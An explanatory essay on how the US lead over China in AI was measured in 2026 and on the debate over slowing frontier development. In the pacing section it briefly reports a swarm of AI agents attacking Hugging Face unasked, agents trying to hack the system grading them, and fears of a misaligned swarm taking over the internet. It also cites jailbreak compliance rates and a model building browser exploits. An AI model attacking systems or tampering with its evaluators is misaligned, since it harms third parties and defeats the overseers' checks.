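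That happened in July with Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series. In *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026), published by the South China Morning Post on 20 July, analysts suggested that the model could narrow the gap with America within "weeks". Three days later the American and British governments' testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the model scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. The analysts may still have been right about other skills, since Raschka puts Kimi K3 only 95 days behind at launch on a broad index.

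A lead that stays the same in months can still grow in ability if progress speeds up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the work would take a person. It estimates that the best models anyone can download are 4.4 months behind the best private ones, whose task length doubles every 5.5 months. The private models can therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. If progress became twice as fast and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, they could handle tasks about three times as long.

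### Computing power

A country's compute is a better guide to the models it may be able to build next than to the ones it has. Compute ratios usually favour the United States far more than the scores do, but they vary widely depending on what the analyst counts.

Anthropic cites a study of company plans showing that Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. This comparison leaves out the American chips that China already has. The research group Epoch AI tracks where chips end up. In its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. A chip in Malaysia counts towards Malaysia's share even if a Chinese company rents it.

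In October 2026 Sullivan, by then teaching at Harvard, gave an estimate that tried to account for such access. He said that China makes only about 4 per cent as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access raise its effective share to nearly 40 per cent, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In the table, the 40 per cent is assumed to be a share of Nvidia's output.

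| What the figure counts | American advantage |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's output against Huawei's, 2027 | 50 to 1 |
| Nvidia's output against Huawei's, 2026 | 25 to 1 |
| Compute available to each country if Washington tightens its controls | 11 to 1 |
| Compute that has landed in each country since 2022 | 7 to 1 |
| Nvidia's output against China's effective access, 2026 | 2.5 to 1 |

The last figure is the least certain, because nobody has good records of smuggling. In another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting another $2.5 billion worth of servers. These sums do not show how Sullivan got from 4 per cent to 40. If he is even roughly right, most of the Chinese industry's compute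 comes from American technology that the export rules were meant to keep from it. Forethought, a research organisation, uses the compute ratio for a different purpose in the 2026 debate about slowing down.

One pair of models shows how far the three measures can diverge. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and DeepSeek released V3.1 that August. Epoch AI scores Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 141.6 and V3.1 at 138.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

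| Measure | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index score | 141.6 | 138.5 | 3 points |
| Release date | 24 February 2025 | 21 August 2025 | 6 months |
| Operations used in training | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 9 to 1 |

The three-point difference is within the margin of error, so the models might be equally good. If DeepSeek's model really did score lower, the six-month gap is a minimum, because DeepSeek had still not caught up. But another DeepSeek model, released in May 2025, scored 141.8, which put the company level with Claude after only three months. The compute figures are also estimates, though a nine-to-one ratio is too large to be a rounding error. DeepSeek came close with about a ninth of the computing power, perhaps because developers learn to train models more efficiently over time. Having nine times the compute therefore does not necessarily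 give a country a model that is nine times as good or years ahead.

### Adoption

The United States could also have better models while the rest of the world mostly uses Chinese ones. Anthropic treats adoption at home and sales abroad as separate parts of the competition, and warns that wide use of slightly weaker models could outweigh a lead in quality. Chinese developers compete mainly on price and on letting customers run the models themselves. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than an American model of similar ability on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive.

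An earlier government study, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, found that DeepSeek trailed American developers in adoption, but that its models were contributing to a rapid rise in the global use of Chinese AI. Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on technological competition, said at Harvard that China was repeating what it had done with solar panels and drones, by copying a technology and selling it cheaply around the world. He called the race increasingly "neck and neck", while Sullivan, at the same event, spoke of a material American lead.

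Both supporters and opponents of selling China an H200 can claim to be protecting the American lead, because the lead can be measured by compute or by adoption. Someone who wants the largest possible lead in compute will refuse the sale, while someone who wants the world to depend on American technology may support it, as Lutnick did with the H20.

### Estimates of the gap between the countries

In June 2026, David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and argued that the United States could lose it through too much regulation (Moriarty 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). The table compares his figure with others.

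| Date | Source | Measure | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| March 2026 | Stanford HAI | Votes on Arena | 39 points, or 2.7% |
| 1 May 2026 | NIST | CAISI's tests in five fields | About 8 months |
| 14 May 2026 | Anthropic | Estimates by others | At least several months |
| June 2026 | Sacks | None given | 6 to 9 months |
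| October 2026 | Sullivan | None given | About 6 months |

Most of the estimates in months agree fairly well. Findings range from no remaining lead to a lead of more than half a year mainly because some are based on votes and others on harder tests. Sacks and Sullivan gave similar figures despite serving presidents of different parties, which suggests that the size of the lead is less disputed than what to do with it. But they may have relied on the same few studies.

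Anthropic's goal of a 12 to 24 month lead by 2028 is well above these estimates. By Epoch's measure, the US lead has reached as much as 14 months since 2023, so the lower end of Anthropic's range has a precedent.

### Estimates of the gap between open and closed models

Many widely quoted figures measure the gap between open-weight and closed models, not the gap between Chinese and American ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access. The two gaps are easy to confuse because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

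| Date | Source | Measure | Lead of closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since January 2026 | Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months, or 8 points, on average |
| March 2026 | Stanford HAI | Votes on Arena | 49 points, or 3.4% |
| 1 September 2026 | Mozilla | Two indexes of ability | 3 points on one, 5 on the other |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Tests of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days |

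The October estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. It supports the other evidence that the leading American models are further ahead in hacking than in general ability.

The gap between American and Chinese models differs from the gap between closed and open ones because some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open. In March the best Chinese model on Arena scored ten points higher than the best open-weight model from any country, so using the gap between open and closed models would have overstated China's lag. Raschka finds that China leads among open-weight models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading closed model and almost three months behind the best Chinese open-weight model.

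Open weights also matter because a rival or a criminal well behind the leader may still have enough ability to do serious damage, which a lag in months does not measure. GLM-5.3, the Chinese model that Barry places six to seven months behind in hacking, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each in a controlled test, according to Bogaart and colleagues. It identified the weaknesses from fixes that had not yet reached users.

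### What the public figures miss

Almost all these estimates compare publicly available models. Developers finish a model before they release it, and some never release their best. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software weaknesses, only to selected partners. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores on his chart earlier with private models.

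Unreleased models can bias the public gap in either direction. Suppose both sides' developers have private versions of their models for some time before release. The true lead is then:

**true lead = public lead + leader's delay − rival's delay**

If the public lead is three months, but the leader waits four months to release a model and its rival waits one, the true lead is six months. If those waits are reversed, the two are level. A leader that delays its releases for safety testing will appear to lose ground even if its private lead has not changed. American officials can ask American laboratories directly, but they depend on intelligence to learn about Chinese ones, much as they did for Soviet missiles.

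A Chinese developer can also improve its model through distillation, which means asking a stronger American model a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping them, but OpenAI and Google have made the same complaint, and a Chinese state-owned outlet has described the practice as a "back door" that the country's laboratories depend on. A lag of a few months may therefore partly measure how quickly Chinese developers can copy, in which case it could grow if American companies cut off their access. Copying is a poor way to overtake the leader, though, because it depends on a stronger model that already exists.

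Theft of the weights themselves could close the gap between the two countries' best models in a day. A thief who copied the file would have the complete model, even if its developer had never released it. He would still need enough chips to run it widely, and he would not learn everything about building the next one from it. If the theft went unnoticed, American officials would continue to estimate a six-month lead.

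## The 2026 dispute over whether the American AI lead is large enough to slow down

By 2026, most estimates expressed in months put the best American AI models six to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones. That September, the heads of several American AI companies said the industry should slow down. Whether the United States could safely do so depended on how large a lead it needed, and people's views on that depended heavily on what they thought China was trying to do.

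### The charge of inflation

Many people in Washington believe that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, and that whoever builds it first will gain lasting dominance. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls this story a "dangerous fiction". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article by one of his co-authors, points out that China's main national plan for AI aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population, and does not mention AGI. In its latest five-year plan, China promises only to "explore development paths" for AGI. The government also has not made a concerted effort to centralise the country's compute, which a large state project to build AGI would require.

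The article also describes who gained from the story. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

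In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that some Americans probably believe in the race while others "may be deliberately inflating" the Chinese threat. They compare the technology industry to earlier groups that had privileged information and a stake in competitive policies. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for a missile manufacturer and insisted in 1958 that the CIA was missing Soviet missile tests, would fit that description.

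A commercial interest does not make a claim false, and here the companies' interests conflict. Anthropic cites Chinese competition as a reason to withhold chips from China, while Nvidia cites it as a reason to sell them. Altman's reported claim is the best candidate for threat inflation by Kaufmann's test, because it concerned a specific project for which the official evidently found no good evidence. But China had published a plan in 2017 to become a world leader in AI by 2030, so the claim, if inflated, exaggerated a real ambition.

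In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) asks whether dropping safety rules would help a country win the AI race, leaving aside whether the race is real. He calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and describes it as a bet that a country can win first and fix the problems later. The bet succeeds only if a temporary gain in speed produces a lasting lead, if safety rules slow developers down enough to matter, and if being first adds more security than hasty development takes away.

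Abiri thinks all three assumptions are wrong, and he gives the most evidence against the first. On Arena, the American lead fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year. These figures exaggerate the change, because Arena percentages mean little and scores bunch together on easy tests. Measured in time, the lead has not collapsed. Epoch AI estimates that it has averaged seven months since 2023, though that is still a short time to win and then deal with the problems left behind.

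### What China can do and what it wants

People who take the race seriously have good evidence about Chinese abilities. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leading American developers despite far less compute. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that it uses to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. Anthropic also argues that a government could start using a new model's military abilities within weeks.

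Anthropic also worries about how carefully Chinese companies handle safety. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. When American government testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. So a Chinese lead could be dangerous even if Beijing did not want to dominate anyone.

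The evidence about Chinese intentions is more mixed. Transformer acknowledges that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, though their companies invest far less than their American competitors. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) counts Alibaba among the established companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than the brightest people in every field. Rendall and his co-authors, who doubt that China is racing, cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

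Much of the argument therefore resembles the one over Soviet bombers, when analysts knew something about the factories and guessed at the plans. The critics are probably right that China had no crash programme for AGI when they wrote. But American agencies were also confident in 1964 that the Soviet Union would not try to match the number of American missiles, and within six years it had more ICBMs than the United States. The Chinese government now treats AI as a tool for economic growth, but it could change its mind, especially if it believed the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage.

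### Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic described two possible versions of 2028. In the one it prefers, Washington has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. The United States is 12 to 24 months ahead, so China doesn't match a 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic thinks this would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules for AI and give Washington more leverage to win Chinese cooperation on safety.

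In the other version, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and these cheap, slightly weaker models are winning customers around the world. The American lead was about that size when the paper appeared, so Anthropic was in effect saying that it would not be enough by 2028, when a gap of a few months might matter more because the models would be far more powerful.

In the paper's preferred scenario, the American lead is also still "growing" at the end, and Anthropic does not describe a point at which the United States would stop trying to extend it. A larger lead might still make restraint easier, because companies would feel less pressure to skip safety tests. It is less certain that it would make China more cooperative, since the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan when only the United States had atomic bombs.

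### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Four months later Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing down without waiting for that lead. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) begins its account on 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" in a post that had 172 million views by the time Mok wrote.

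On 12 September, Dario Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how quickly they make their models more capable. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to, and had also tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that in six to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

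He called his proposal pacing, by which he meant giving companies enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm that they had done so. It did not mean a halt to training. His plan has three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
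- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Altman and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, responded favourably. Karpf agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Eisenhower had wanted to stop nuclear tests "in order to freeze our advantage", and a company can have the same motive. Such a motive would not make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason for someone other than the leading companies to decide the pace.

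### How far a leader can slow

Under the plan in Amodei's essay, as *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises it, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, because China could pull ahead if they slowed by more. Amodei agreed with Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, that this would be a grave danger. Bessent had called it America's biggest AI risk in June, according to *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026).

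Simple arithmetic shows how much time such a slowdown could buy. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead, the rival keeps to its usual pace, and the leader slows to a fixed fraction of that pace. Then:

**months until the rival catches up = lead ÷ (1 − leader's pace)**

| Leader's pace, as a share of the rival's | Months until the rival catches up | Progress the leader makes, in months of normal work | Extra time gained |
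|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (a full stop) | 7 | 0 | 7 months |
| 50% | 14 | 7 | 7 months |
| 75% | 28 | 21 | 7 months |
| 90% | 70 | 63 | 7 months |

A gentle slowdown lasts longer than a full stop, but the total delay always equals the lead. If the leader also subtracts three months to allow for uncertainty, it can delay by only four months.

Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" before models became critically dangerous. A lead of six to nine months is too short to allow that delay on its own, though the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic had set as its target in May could be enough. With a shorter lead, China would have to slow down as well, either by agreement or because it has fewer chips. Amodei asked for both, which allowed him to argue that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice "the United States’ lead in AI".

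Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the idea of a "lead" too vague to base policy on. A country could have the best model for mathematics while its rival has more robots and uses AI in more factories. He would ask whether an advantage lets one side do something the other cannot counter, such as disabling its rival's weapons with a cyberattack, and whether the advantage would outlast the next model release. He also warns that a very large American lead could give Beijing a reason to act against Taiwan or American companies before the lead became permanent, so extending the lead could make the United States less safe.

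### The answers from Washington and Beijing

President Trump answered, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that "we are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). He did not dispute the size of the lead but wanted to keep it, whereas Amodei thought the country could give up part of it to slow down. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

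David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had already warned in June against losing the lead through regulation. He had made a similar case in January 2025, after DeepSeek released a strong model. In remarks that Transformer quotes, he complained that President Biden's AI order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". But Sacks also defines winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". By that measure, the United States could develop new models more slowly and keep winning, as long as it kept selling its existing ones and customers still preferred them.

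The administration did accept some precautions. In November Amodei noted that the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and that its Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators.

Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The state-run Global Times interviewed three Chinese researchers, who were also critical. One, Xiang Ligang, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Another, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

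Xiang described the plan accurately. Its two halves fit together for an American, because holding China back gives the United States more time to be careful, but to Beijing the plan looks like a request to stay behind. Churchill's proposed naval holiday had the same weakness. It would have saved Britain and Germany money but preserved Britain's lead, and Germany turned it down.

Some Chinese AI researchers are also uneasy about the race. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek. Liu expected AI to match his own specialised programming skills within six months or a year, but saw no point in holding back because other companies would build the same models anyway. He wanted advanced AI to be cheap and open to everyone, and "especially" did not want Anthropic to control it. The post is one person's view, and Liu was thinking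 of rival companies more than rival countries. Still, it suggests that an American lead meant to make AI safer can strengthen a Chinese engineer's reasons for trying to catch up.

### Forethought's argument about compute

On 29 October the research organisation Forethought published the most detailed argument that the United States could afford to slow down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, takes it for granted that pacing would make AI safer and asks only what it would do to American security. Pacing here means running research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that companies spend on it, while continuing to put existing AI to use. The argument has these premises:

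1. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. This is a lead of several years, and it matters more than a lead of a few months in the models themselves.
2. AI increasingly does AI research, so compute increasingly buys research speed. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good.
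3. The United States could therefore give up part of its lead in models and still match China's research speed with a fraction of its compute. It could spend the rest on safety and security.
4. Even if the two countries' models stayed level, the United States could run about nine times as much AI, including several defenders for every Chinese attacker.
5. Going as fast as possible also wastes time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already cost OpenAI weeks or months, and it had notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents.

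The key numbers in the second premise fit a simple rule in which research speed rises with the square root of compute, since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.9. The rule is an assumption, used here to show what the argument implies.

| American laboratory's research compute, as a multiple of its Chinese counterpart's | Relative research speed |
|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 |

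By this rule, an American laboratory could cut its research compute by more than 40 per cent, from 3.5 times its rival's to twice, and still progress 1.4 times as fast as that rival.

The record so far does not show an advantage of that size. If American laboratories had been working 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, their lead would have grown by almost 11 months every year, and Epoch AI's estimates show nothing close to that. Perhaps compute is only now starting to speed up research, as AI takes over more of the work. Or perhaps Chinese companies make up the difference by copying, which would help the case for pacing because slower American progress would leave them less to copy.

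Parrack agrees that copying and theft could make the American lead an illusion, and argues that pacing would give companies time to improve their security. Parrack also considers three ways the compute argument might fail.

If China pooled its compute in a single project while American companies remained divided, it could remove the American research advantage without changing the national totals. Suppose the leading Chinese laboratory has a third of the country's compute. If the government gave it the rest, the American laboratory's advantage would fall from 3.5 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1. If the Chinese laboratory started with less than about 29 per cent, the pooled project would have more compute than its American rival. American companies could pool their compute too, but competition law might stop them. For now, China is making no concerted effort to centralise compute, so this is more a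 danger to watch for than an existing one.

Export controls might also fail while the United States was slowing down. Jake Sullivan's estimate of China's effective access to chips already implies an American advantage of only about 2.5 to 1. In the fourth premise, Parrack calculates that if China spent half its compute on research and an American laboratory matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left as China for running AI. At 2.5 to 1, it would have only four times as much.

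| American compute for each unit of China's | China spends on research | America spends to match it | Left over, America to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.5 to 0.5, or 17 to 1 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 to 0.5, or 4 to 1 |

The remaining danger is that the United States might slow too much by mistake and let China pull ahead. Parrack's fourth premise offers some reassurance if the two countries end up level, since the side with more compute can run more copies of an equally good model. It offers less if the Chinese model is clearly better, because extra copies of a model that cannot detect an intrusion may not help.

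How bad that mistake would be depends on how much a small lead matters. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters think that once AI can do AI research on its own, any gap between the leader and its rivals will keep growing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Someone who believes this will not want to risk even a brief Chinese lead, however many chips the United States has. But the same belief implies that progress will soon become extremely fast, which is when Amodei most wants time for safety work.

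### Limits on speed and on ability

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that Congress turn pacing into law. The law would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators, and it would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. Amodei still thought that stopping AI development was neither possible nor desirable, and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also said that Anthropic had several times given up a substantial part of its commercial lead to do what it thought was right. That is evidence that a company can hold back, but the United States loses nothing when one American company loses its lead to another.

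On 30 November, Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman suggested a different kind of limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that they want laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

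Under this standard, a laboratory would have to stop at the limit whether its nearest rival was a month or three years behind. The standard requires measuring AI ability instead of estimating the lead, and it works only if every laboratory near the limit joins.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It is 1 divided by the average probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

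Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also argued that limiting it would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. This training can make a model much better at hacking or writing software without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a laboratory could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. Kaplan's objections concern the choice of measure and leave open whether a limit on ability is a good idea.

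### Has anyone named a sufficient lead?

Several people in this dispute have mentioned a specific size for the lead, but none has promised that a slowdown would begin when the United States reached it.

| Source | Lead mentioned | Its purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | "Healthy" | To "cash in" partly, if safety requires it |
| Amodei, speaking to ChinaTalk | Two years | An example, in which six months go to safety |
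| Anthropic, May 2026 | 12 to 24 months | A target for 2028 |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Whatever the lead is | The most by which democracies could slow |
| Trump, September 2026 | None given | To keep |
| Parrack, October 2026 | Nine times China's compute | Enough to start pacing now |

Amodei's example in the ChinaTalk interview comes closest. He said that if the United States were two years ahead, "maybe" it could spend six months of that on making its own AI safe and still be 18 months ahead. In September 2026 he called for a slowdown when the whole lead was probably less than nine months. He had come to think that the technology was more dangerous, so he was willing to accept more risk with a smaller lead. This is a rare case of someone lowering the required margin because of the technology rather than the rival. He still wanted Washington to increase the lead.

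Parrack comes closer to a working rule, suggesting that the United States might use, for example, twice as much compute for research as China does. This is a ratio standard, but at first it would leave the United States a lot of room to slow down. If China devoted half its compute to research, the United States would need only about a ninth of its own to use twice as much.

Company safety policies mostly use conditions other than the size of a lead. The commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI that Amadori and colleagues cite concern dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Some of the promises in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also depend on whether other developers take the same precautions. Neither condition specifies how many months ahead a company must be before it slows down. A model could gain one of these dangerous abilities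 whether its developer was ahead of China or behind.
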